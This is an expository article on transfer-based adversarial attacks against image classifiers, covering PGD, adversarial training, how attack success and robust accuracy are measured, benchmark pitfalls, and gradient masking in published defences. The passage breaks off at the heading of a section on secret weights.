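# Do more transferable adversarial attacks make target models less robust?

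## Surrogates, targets and the three questions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also reported that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another, even one with different layers or different training data.

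Because of this second effect, called transfer, an attacker doesn't need to see inside the model they want to fool (the target model). They can build the adversarial example on a model of their own (the surrogate model) and apply it to the target unchanged. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred methods of attacking this way, most of them designed to make transfer happen more often. A model is robust to the extent that it still classifies correctly under every change within the attacker's limits. Asking whether better transfer makes target models less robust combines three questions, which are easier to separate once the basic concepts have been explained.

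### How an attacker builds one

A classifier gives each image a score for every class, and a loss function turns those scores and the correct label into one number, which is large when the model is wrong. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. Both use the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls with a small change in each parameter (for training) or pixel (for an attack).

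Attacking a model is trivial if there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Attackers are therefore given a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. In most work on images, it caps the change to each pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Digital images usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so budgets appear as fractions like 4/255 or 16/255. Some experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm), and budgets under the two norms are not interchangeable.

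*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the inputs, so a perturbation $\eta$ adds $w^\top \eta$ to it. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

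Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Over a larger budget the loss bends and a single step can miss, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

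$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ the step size. $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of all images within the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into that set. In order:

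1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Keep only its sign, and move every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step of 2 and seven rounds. Take a pixel value that starts at 120. It may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Four upward steps bring it to 128, a fifth would bring it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. If the gradient changes sign in the sixth round, the value drops to 126. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

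Transfer experiments commonly use a looser setting. Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value can change by the full budget only if its gradient never changes sign. Many of the methods they review keep this loop and change one part of it, for instance by averaging gradients over several steps or by transforming the image before the surrogate processes it. Most attacks here are also untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A "targeted" attack aims for one particular wrong label, and the term is unrelated to the target model.

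### What the attacker can get at

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and gradients and can run PGD on it directly. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs. Wang and colleagues divide query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label it returns. In both, the attacker sends many inputs and adjusts the adversarial example based on the outputs.

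A transferred attack needs neither the target's gradient nor queries to the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) describe the strict version in *Defense That Attacks*, where the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while building the adversarial example. The attacker hopes that changing the input in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss will also raise the target's.

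*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, was an early study of attacks that use a stand-in model. It looked at malware hidden in PDF files and compared an attacker who had the detector with one who knew only its type and the features it used. The less informed attacker collected similar data, trained what the paper already called a surrogate classifier, and ran gradient descent on it, staying within a maximum distance from the original file.

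### How transfer came to light

Szegedy and colleagues ran their clearest test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half of the 60,000 training images, and a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the other half. They built adversarial examples on the first network, using the smallest distortions that fooled it every time. These examples produced error rates of 26.2% on the differently shaped network and 5.9% on the network with separate training data. Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%.

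So the attacks did transfer at that distortion size, but only weakly. Enlarging the distortions by roughly 40% on average raised the two error rates to 98% and 43%, while stronger noise still had almost no effect. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the perturbation budget is reported with it.

This curiosity became a practical attack a few years later. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network hosted by the online service MetaMind, seeing only the labels it returned. They had the service label a small set of images and trained a local network on the results. They then generated new images by moving the old ones in directions where the local network's output changed quickly, had those labelled too, and trained again. They built adversarial examples on the local network and submitted them to the hosted network,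 which misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack is a hybrid because it used queries to train the surrogate, then transferred the examples without further adjustment.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer across five kinds of classifier, from neural networks to decision trees, again on handwritten digits. Between neural networks trained on separate parts of the data, at least 49% of the adversarial examples carried over. Between different kinds of classifier, transfer depended heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target. Decision trees were the easiest to fool. The neural network was the hardest, and its error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the kind of model that supplied the examples.

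### Two families of image model

Nearly all the later experiments draw their surrogates and targets from two families. One is the convolutional neural network, which slides the same small filters across the image and stacks many layers of them. Each layer works on neighbourhoods of pixels, and if an object moves within the picture, the layer's response moves with it. The ResNets used throughout this literature are convolutional.

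A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them like the words of a sentence. A 224 by 224 pixel image, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Self-attention layers let every patch use information from every other patch, starting at the first layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and explain that the model has to learn from data almost all the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network.

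An adversarial example that transfers from one family to the other has to work on two models that combine pixels in quite different ways, so papers on transfer treat this as the hard case.

### Standard and adversarial training

The targets also differ in how their makers trained them. Standard training looks for parameters that keep the average loss low on ordinary images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

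A model trained this way is undefended. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images altered by their one-step method. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets a network can overfit to one-step examples and then show no robustness at all against PGD, and they turned the idea into a min-max problem:

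$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big)$$

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization finds parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on the current model, updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats with new attacks, because the old ones were computed for the earlier parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies updating at the worst-case image if the inner problem is solved exactly and the loss is smooth, but neither condition quite holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

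The inner maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget, but an attack such as PGD is only a search procedure and may not find the worst one.

### Three questions inside one

Suppose a new method raises the share of images on which transferred attacks fool a target model from 30% to 60%. By the formal definition, the target is as robust as before. Its parameters have not changed, and the inner maximum depends on those parameters, the data and the budget, not on the attack method. Measured robustness does depend on the attack, and Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging example. The new figure might therefore correct an estimate that was too generous, or it might add nothing to what a white-box attack on the same target had already revealed. In a looser, everyday sense, a model's robustness depends on the attackers it actually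 faces, so a better transferred attack is bad news for the owner of a model whose parameters are secret. Arguments about transfer often shift between these two senses.

Gains measured on undefended targets may not hold against adversarially trained ones. A transferred attack exploits whatever the surrogate and the target have in common, and adversarial training changes the target's gradients and the features it relies on. Wang and colleagues build their examples on a ResNet-50 by default and report results for eight undefended models (including the ResNet-50) and five defences, one of which is adversarial training. Their tables also give one average across all thirteen, which a method could raise by improving only on the undefended models. The surrogate's training matters too. To separate these effects, Awad and colleagues took surrogates and targets with and without adversarial training,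 from both architecture families, and tested all four combinations of training.

A further question is how a property that makes a model a good surrogate affects a target that has it. The property that gets most attention is a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes little as the image changes. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examines smoothness together with the similarity between the gradients of surrogate and target, but it does so to build better surrogates, and by default it assumes a target trained on the ordinary data. Any network can play either role, however, and a company that trains its own model for smoothness is changing a target. The effect on that model's robustness is not obvious. An attacker's gradient stays accurate over a longer distance on a smooth loss, which ought to help both PGD and transfer. But a smooth loss also can't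 rise as far above what its gradient at the original image predicts, which ought to protect the model. The size of the gradient matters too, and training for smoothness may change it.

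## How transfer and robustness are measured

Each of these questions compares how often transferred attacks fool a target with how robust that target is. Papers usually report the first as an attack success rate, but they count successes differently. They also use different budgets, images and surrogates, and these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as a success

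The papers that matter most here use four rules:

- Zhang and colleagues count an image only if the surrogate and the target both classify the original correctly and both get the altered version wrong.
- Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every image on which the target's prediction changes. The correct label plays no part.
- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, first discard any image that one of the models under comparison gets wrong. They then give the share of the remaining images on which the target errs.
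- Awad and colleagues give the target's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images and the surrogate misclassifies every altered version. The table below uses invented numbers and sorts the images by how the two models classify them.

| Number of images | Surrogate on the original | Target on the original | Target on the altered image |
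|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | right | right | wrong |
| 48 | right | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong, same label as before |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong, different label |

Zhang and colleagues would count 32 of the 100 images as successes, a rate of 32%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues would divide those 32 by the 80 images that both models classified correctly before the attack, which gives 40%. Djilani and colleagues would also count the 8 images in the third row and the 4 in the last, which gives 44% of all 100 images. Awad and colleagues would report an accuracy of 48%, and 12 of the 52 errors were present before the attack.

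Some measurements include mistakes the target would make without an attack. Awad and colleagues draw their 2,000 test images uniformly from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, so both ordinary mistakes and the attack lower the target's score. The benchmark formula used by Wang, Ge and colleagues also counts every misclassified example. They report that an adversarially trained target has an error rate of 40.0% under the one-step method and 40.6% under a ten-step method with momentum. Ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that error, in which case the attacks would add very little.

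Filtering the images avoids this problem, but it ties the result to the list of models, because adding a model can remove images from the test. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark of 5,000 ImageNet images that all its targets classify correctly. They report accuracy instead of success rate, partly so that others can add targets later without recalculating everything. The two figures add up to 100% on the filtered images, so an accuracy of 40% means that the attack made the target misclassify 60% of them. The same accuracy in Awad and colleagues' results also reflects the target's ordinary errors.

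The measured fooling rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *NAT* (2025), which presents an attack built on a convolutional surrogate, reports an average fooling rate of 25.0% on seven transformers with one query, 44.9% with 10, and 53.5% with 40. Only the one-query rate is comparable with results for a method that submits a single image.

### Allowing for how hard the target is to fool

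A low transfer success rate may mean that the surrogate and the target share few weaknesses. It may also mean that the target is hard to fool by any method. To separate these, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide one rate by another:

$$\text{normalised transfer success} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate on the target}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

The denominator is the same attack's success rate when run directly on the target. Suppose a transferred attack fools each of two targets on 10% of images. If the white-box version fools the first target on every image and the second on 20%, the normalised scores are 0.1 and 0.5. The score of 0.5 means that an attacker with no access to the second target succeeds half as often as one with full access.

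The ratio is undefined if the white-box attack never succeeds, and a weak white-box attack inflates it. This can easily happen because attacks designed for transfer aren't necessarily good white-box attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that white-box PGD succeeded on 32.2% of their images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. All six transfer methods they tested did worse when run directly on the same model, and one of them, OPS, succeeded on 13.4%. If PGD and OPS transferred to this model equally often, OPS would have a normalised score 2.4 times as high, only because its white-box success rate is lower.

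### Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

Robust accuracy is very hard to compute exactly because it depends on every allowed perturbation of each image. Djilani and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead attack the model and measure the share of images it still classifies correctly. This share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation that works. Suppose a model classifies 88 of 100 images correctly and PGD fools it on 60 of those. Its robust accuracy on this set is at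 most 28%. If a second attack fools it on 5 of the remaining 28, the bound falls to 23%.

A weak attack gives a loose bound, so an evaluator who chooses a poor step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove much of this discretion. It is a fixed collection of attacks with no parameters for the evaluator to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Some of the attacks follow the target's gradients, and others don't use gradients, which helps when the gradients are misleading.

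RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank defended models at fixed budgets. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Scores measured with the same attack and budget are comparable, though each is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

Research on transfer has no equally settled standard. Djilani and colleagues argue that recent papers on transferred and query attacks still rely on large budgets, small networks and undefended targets. They checked the experiments behind ten well-known explanations of transfer and found no defended target for five of them. The budgets in those ten range from 2/255 per pixel value to a Euclidean length of 15, which makes the results hard to compare with one another.

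Djilani and colleagues prefer their success rate to robust accuracy when they compare attacks, because robust accuracy also falls when a model is bad at its task. An attack's success rate and the model's measured robust accuracy under that attack add up to 100% only when the model classifies every original correctly. For the invented target above, the success rate is 44% by their rule and the accuracy after the attack is 48%.

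### One surrogate, three settings

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much the setting alone can change a result. They used an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate throughout and three other undefended models as targets: the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. They ran every attack on 500 images that all the models had classified correctly. They compared PGD with six attacks designed for transfer, at the common budget of 16/255 and at RobustBench's 4/255. They also ran a targeted version at 16/255, in which the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label.

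Four of the six transfer attacks show the pattern well. BFA disrupts features inside the surrogate, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, MEF searches for a flat maximum, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image. The figures are success rates averaged over the three targets.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
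|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS is the best attack in every column, but its success rate drops from 71.9% to 14.3% when the perturbation budget is cut to a quarter. It drops to 11.7% at the full budget when the attack must make the model output a chosen label. When the attack must do this with a budget of 4/255, a setting that Wang, Zheng and colleagues call overly strict, its success rate averages 0.3%.

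OPS still fooled its own surrogate, the ResNet-50, on 96.4% of images at 4/255 and made it give the chosen label every time at 16/255, so the loss was in transfer. This is less clear for AWT and BFA, which produced the chosen label on only 13.6% and 27.0% of images even on the surrogate. Their near-zero targeted transfer scores are therefore little evidence of whether a successful targeted attack would have transferred.

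### Distortion or shared weakness?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the usual setting overstates how much the models have in common. A perturbation of 16/255 can damage the parts of the image that the task depends on, so many models may misclassify the image for different reasons, without sharing a particular weakness with the surrogate. A smaller budget leaves more of the image intact. Requiring the attack to produce a chosen label also helps, because general damage is unlikely to push several models towards the same arbitrary class.

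This worry is reasonable, but the size of the permitted change can't by itself explain why OPS fooled the targets on 71.9% of images. In the paper's own results, PGD used the same surrogate and the same 16/255 limit but fooled them on only 6.2%. Distortion may still contribute, since two perturbations within the same limit can damage an image by very different amounts. One might lay coarse patterns over the object while the other scatters fine noise across the background.

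Measured transfer also depends on the surrogate. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues built the PGD examples on an adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD's average success against undefended models at 16/255 rose to 78.5%. They take this as a sign that the setting is too permissive. But the experiment doesn't distinguish that explanation from the possibility that the gradients of an adversarially trained surrogate point to features all the models rely on, which would be a genuine shared weakness.

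A control would help, such as the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues used on MNIST. A stricter control for a modern attack would add the perturbation built for one photograph to a different photograph. If the target models failed nearly as often, general damage to the image would be the more likely cause.

The stricter settings can also understate transfer. Two models can share the directions that lead out of the correct class but differ in which class those directions lead to, and a test that requires a chosen label would miss what they share. A small budget makes it harder to cross the target's decision boundary in any direction, including a shared one. The 14.3% figure is therefore the transfer rate at a budget of 4/255, not a true rate that 71.9% exaggerates. It is the better figure to compare with a robust accuracy because the ImageNet leaderboard uses the same budget.

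Large budgets can also hide differences between surrogates by pushing all the success rates close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues used two surrogates to attack a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. One surrogate had standard training, and the other was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. At 4/255, the success rate was 70.7% with the standard surrogate and 88.5% with the other. At 16/255, the rates were 98.6% and 100.0%.

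### Weak baselines and unequal effort

New attacks often look strong because their inventors compare them with weak baselines. TA-Bench implements more than thirty methods and tests most of them under common conditions, using each of ten models in turn as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The simplest attack, I-FGSM (PGD without the random start), left the targets with an average accuracy of 91.58%. The best combination of existing methods that Li and colleagues found cut this to 42.42%. It uses random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum.

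Several published improvements disappeared against this stronger baseline. NAA, for example, attacks important neurons inside the surrogate. When Li and colleagues added it to I-FGSM, the targets' accuracy fell by nearly 19 points, to 72.65%. Adding it to the stronger baseline made the attack slightly weaker than it was without NAA, with accuracy at 42.60%. A few methods kept an advantage, including one that passes more of the gradient through a network's skip connections.

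Some methods also use far more computation than others. VT, for example, computes 20 gradients at every step, each on a noisy copy of the image. When Li and colleagues gave a plain attack the same kind of copies and the same number of gradients, but left out VT's own idea, the plain attack was stronger than VT. They found the same for two other methods, IR and TAIG, and concluded that averaging gradients over altered images may account for most of the improvement that the original papers attributed to something else.

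Papers also differ in how they preprocess images for the target model. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs, but many papers skip this step or do only part of it. For I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate, applying the full procedure raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. The change is small but consistently favours the defender, and an attacker who doesn't know the procedure can't fully plan for it.

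Three years later, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that weak baselines were still widespread. In their tests at 16/255, VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some image-transforming methods also did worse than DEM, an early method of that type. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, including papers that compare a new image-transforming attack with gradient-based ones, which tend to be weaker.

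The reported averages also need care because they include the surrogate, a ResNet-50. I-FGSM fools this model on 99.6% of images, which is white-box success, not transfer. Without the surrogate, I-FGSM's average drops from 27.7% to 21.7%.

In nearly all of these tests, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same data, which a real attacker may not have. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected separate sets of images from Bing and Google for simple tasks such as telling cats from dogs. They varied whether the surrogate and the target shared the same image source, class balance and architecture. Over about 13,000 tests, mismatches in each of the three noticeably weakened the attacks. Success rates measured between two ImageNet models are therefore probably higher than an attacker with different data would achieve.

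### Random seeds and the choice of images

Two networks with the same design and training data still differ if their training began from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues trained three copies of each surrogate from different random seeds and reported the average success rate with an error bar. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on surrogates with standard training fooled a ResNet-50 on 54.3% of images at 4/255, with an acceptably small error bar of ±2.9 points.

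On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, some of the error bars were much larger. At 16/255, surrogates with standard training fooled a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) on 61.7% of images, plus or minus 4.7. Surrogates trained with a penalty on the gradient with respect to their weights reached 67.5%, plus or minus 15.9. A researcher with only one copy of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. That mistake is less likely when the gap is larger. Penalising the gradient with respect to the input raised success against a MobileNet at 8/255 from 18.3% to 65.2%, a gain much larger than the error bar of 16.4 points.

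Both 2026 comparisons report single values for their ResNet-50 surrogate, without error bars across seeds, which makes close results hard to rank. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, BFA, AWT and MEF rank in that order at 16/255, within two points of each other, but the order reverses at 4/255, so neither ranking deserves much trust.

The target's seed also matters. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 100 targets on MNIST that matched the surrogate in everything except their initial weights. They built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all 100,000 examples, but averaged only 0.02 among examples built from the same digit.

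In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, whether an example transferred depended much more on which digit the attacker started from than on which perturbation they found. Their attack stays very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and the results may differ for photographs and larger budgets. But if the pattern holds there, two papers can get quite different success rates for the same attack and the same models just by sampling different images. Keeping only images that every model classifies correctly would add to this, because those images are probably easier than average to classify and harder to attack, and each model added to the comparison makes the selection stricter.

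## What a transferred attack shows about a target's robustness

Transfer success rates and robust accuracy often describe the same model, but their definitions do not imply that robust accuracy falls when transfer success rises.

### The upper-bound argument

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a target classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A transferred attack within that budget uses one of those perturbations for each image, even though the attacker computed it on another model. The target's accuracy under a transferred attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy, as is its accuracy under any other attack within the budget. A better transferred attack can lower the bound but can't change the robust accuracy of a fixed target.

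This holds only if the attack stays within the perturbation budget used to define robust accuracy. Accuracy under a transferred attack at 16/255 doesn't bound robust accuracy at 4/255, because the adversarial examples may lie outside the smaller budget.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same point in terms of error. They distinguish a model's true adversarial risk (one minus its robust accuracy, if every mistake counts equally) from the risk measured with a particular attack, and call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Measured adversarial risk can only underestimate the true risk, unlike ordinary test error, which is correct on average.

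If an evaluator runs a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ on a target $f$, there are two ways to combine the results:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(a(x))=y \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}\big] \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr\big[f(a(x))=y\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the image after attack $a$. The middle term is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, and the last is its accuracy under the single strongest attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting image by image, as in the middle term, but notes that the two figures are often very close.

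### Ten broken images out of seventy

Suppose a target model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly. It still classifies 35 of those 70 correctly under a white-box attack, 68 under an old transferred attack, and 60 under a new one. The transfer success rate on the 70 images has risen from 2.9% (2 images) to 14.3% (10 images), so a paper introducing the new attack could fairly report that its success rate is five times as high.

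Assume that the white-box attack had already broken the two images that the old transferred attack broke. The estimate of robust accuracy was then 35% before the new attack, and it falls only if the new attack breaks images that the white-box attack missed. If all ten images it breaks are among the 35 that the white-box attack broke, the estimate stays at 35%. If three are new, it drops to 32%, and if all ten are new, it drops to 25%. The averages are the same in all three cases, so a paper that reports only averages doesn't show whether the new attack changed the estimate.

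Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 with PGD and with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly shifted copies of the image. PGD left an accuracy of 47%, and SPSA, the weaker attack, left 51%. Only 0.2% of all images withstood PGD but not SPSA, so adding SPSA would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by 0.2 points. This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because SPSA queries the target. But a transferred attack has even less information about the target, so it seems unlikely to lower the bound by much more for a model like this one.

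White-box attacks can also outperform transferred attacks by more than in the invented example. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Djilani and colleagues measured a success rate of 43.84% for the white-box AutoAttack and 2.92% for LGV, a transferred attack that uses many further-trained copies of its surrogate. Tripling LGV's success rate would not necessarily lower the estimate of that model's robust accuracy.

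### When the white-box attack fails

An attacker with the target's parameters can do everything a transfer attacker can do, including building examples on a surrogate. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as any transferred one. But PGD is only one white-box attack, and it relies on the target's gradients. If those gradients are zero, random or misleading, which is called gradient masking, PGD can fail on images where other attacks easily succeed.

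Suppose another target also classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, but the white-box attack leaves 55 right and a transferred attack leaves only 20. The white-box attack broke 15 images and the transferred attack broke 50, so the white-box attack missed at least 35 images that had a working perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 20%, or at most 5% if the two attacks broke entirely different images. The transferred attack corrected the estimate of the target's robustness by at least 35 points but did not change the robustness itself.

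In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that this problem was common. They examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradients that an ordinary attack could not use. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness when classifying, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

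The table gives the accuracy of three defences under different attacks. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 for the first two, on CIFAR-10, and 2/255 for the third, on ImageNet.

| Defence | Original white-box attack | Transferred attack | Better attack on the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 67% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | none | 75% | 10% |
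| High-level guided denoiser | none | 75% | 0% |

Only the first row shows transfer exposing gradient masking. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the colour usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is useless. The defence's inventors designed an attack for this encoding, trained the model against it, and reported 80% accuracy. But they also tested the model on adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained model, which cut accuracy to 67%, so the model's robust accuracy couldn't have been 80%.

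The transferred attack still revealed only part of the error. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when classifying but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, which lowered accuracy to 30%. In their comparison, a model adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy.

When a transferred attack fails, it can make a target look more robust than it is, as happened with PixelDefend. This defense alters each image to make it more typical of the training data before classifying it. Its inventors considered a gradient attack on the whole procedure impractical, so they used examples transferred from the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the strongest of these attacks, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy, but the SPSA attack reduced this to 10%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% using approximate gradients.

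The denoiser, a network that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, had won a defence competition against more than a hundred attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Its supposed white-box test also used examples transferred from the undefended classifier. The denoiser did not mask its gradients, and ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. The 75% accuracy on transferred examples was a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the defence's users could learn almost nothing about robust accuracy from it.

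### Transfer as a check on other attacks

These failures changed how researchers test defences. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes a transferred attack even when the evaluator has the target's parameters. They suggest using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, such as the same model without its defence, and also trying a strong adversarially trained model or several surrogates at once. The evaluator then checks that the transferred attack succeeds less often than the white-box attacks. If it succeeds more often, the white-box attack needs improving, and a good place to start is with the images that only the transferred attack broke.

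A transferred attack that beats a white-box attack is strong evidence of gradient masking, but one that does worse is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound, because the surrogate may be a poor match for the target. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that transferred attacks had almost no effect on an object detector called EMS-YOLO, while white-box attacks did severe damage. The paper treats this pattern as inconsistent with gradient masking. The usual warning sign is absent, but a white-box attack can do a lot of damage and still miss many perturbations that would also work. The paper's other evidence is more persuasive, especially that the attack kept getting stronger as it took more steps. It leaves query attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

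Many evaluators now get a similar check from AutoAttack, which *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes as the de facto standard. It includes Square, a query attack that doesn't use gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its new defence doesn't mask gradients, partly because Square was weaker than each of AutoAttack's white-box attacks. If a target has already been tested with AutoAttack, a new transferred attack lowers the estimate of its robustness only if it breaks images that AutoAttack didn't. To show that a new method changes what we know about a target's robustness, its inventor could run it on those images alone.

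Masking can still occur by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, reports gradients of exactly zero in two kinds of trained network. The networks were so confident that limited numerical precision reduced the gradient to zero. A modified loss function fixed the problem. Even evaluators who design attacks for a specific defence can miss its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had tested with such attacks. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues found that query attacks sometimes worked better than gradient attacks and concluded that evaluators can't automate the search for the right attack.

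### If the weights are secret

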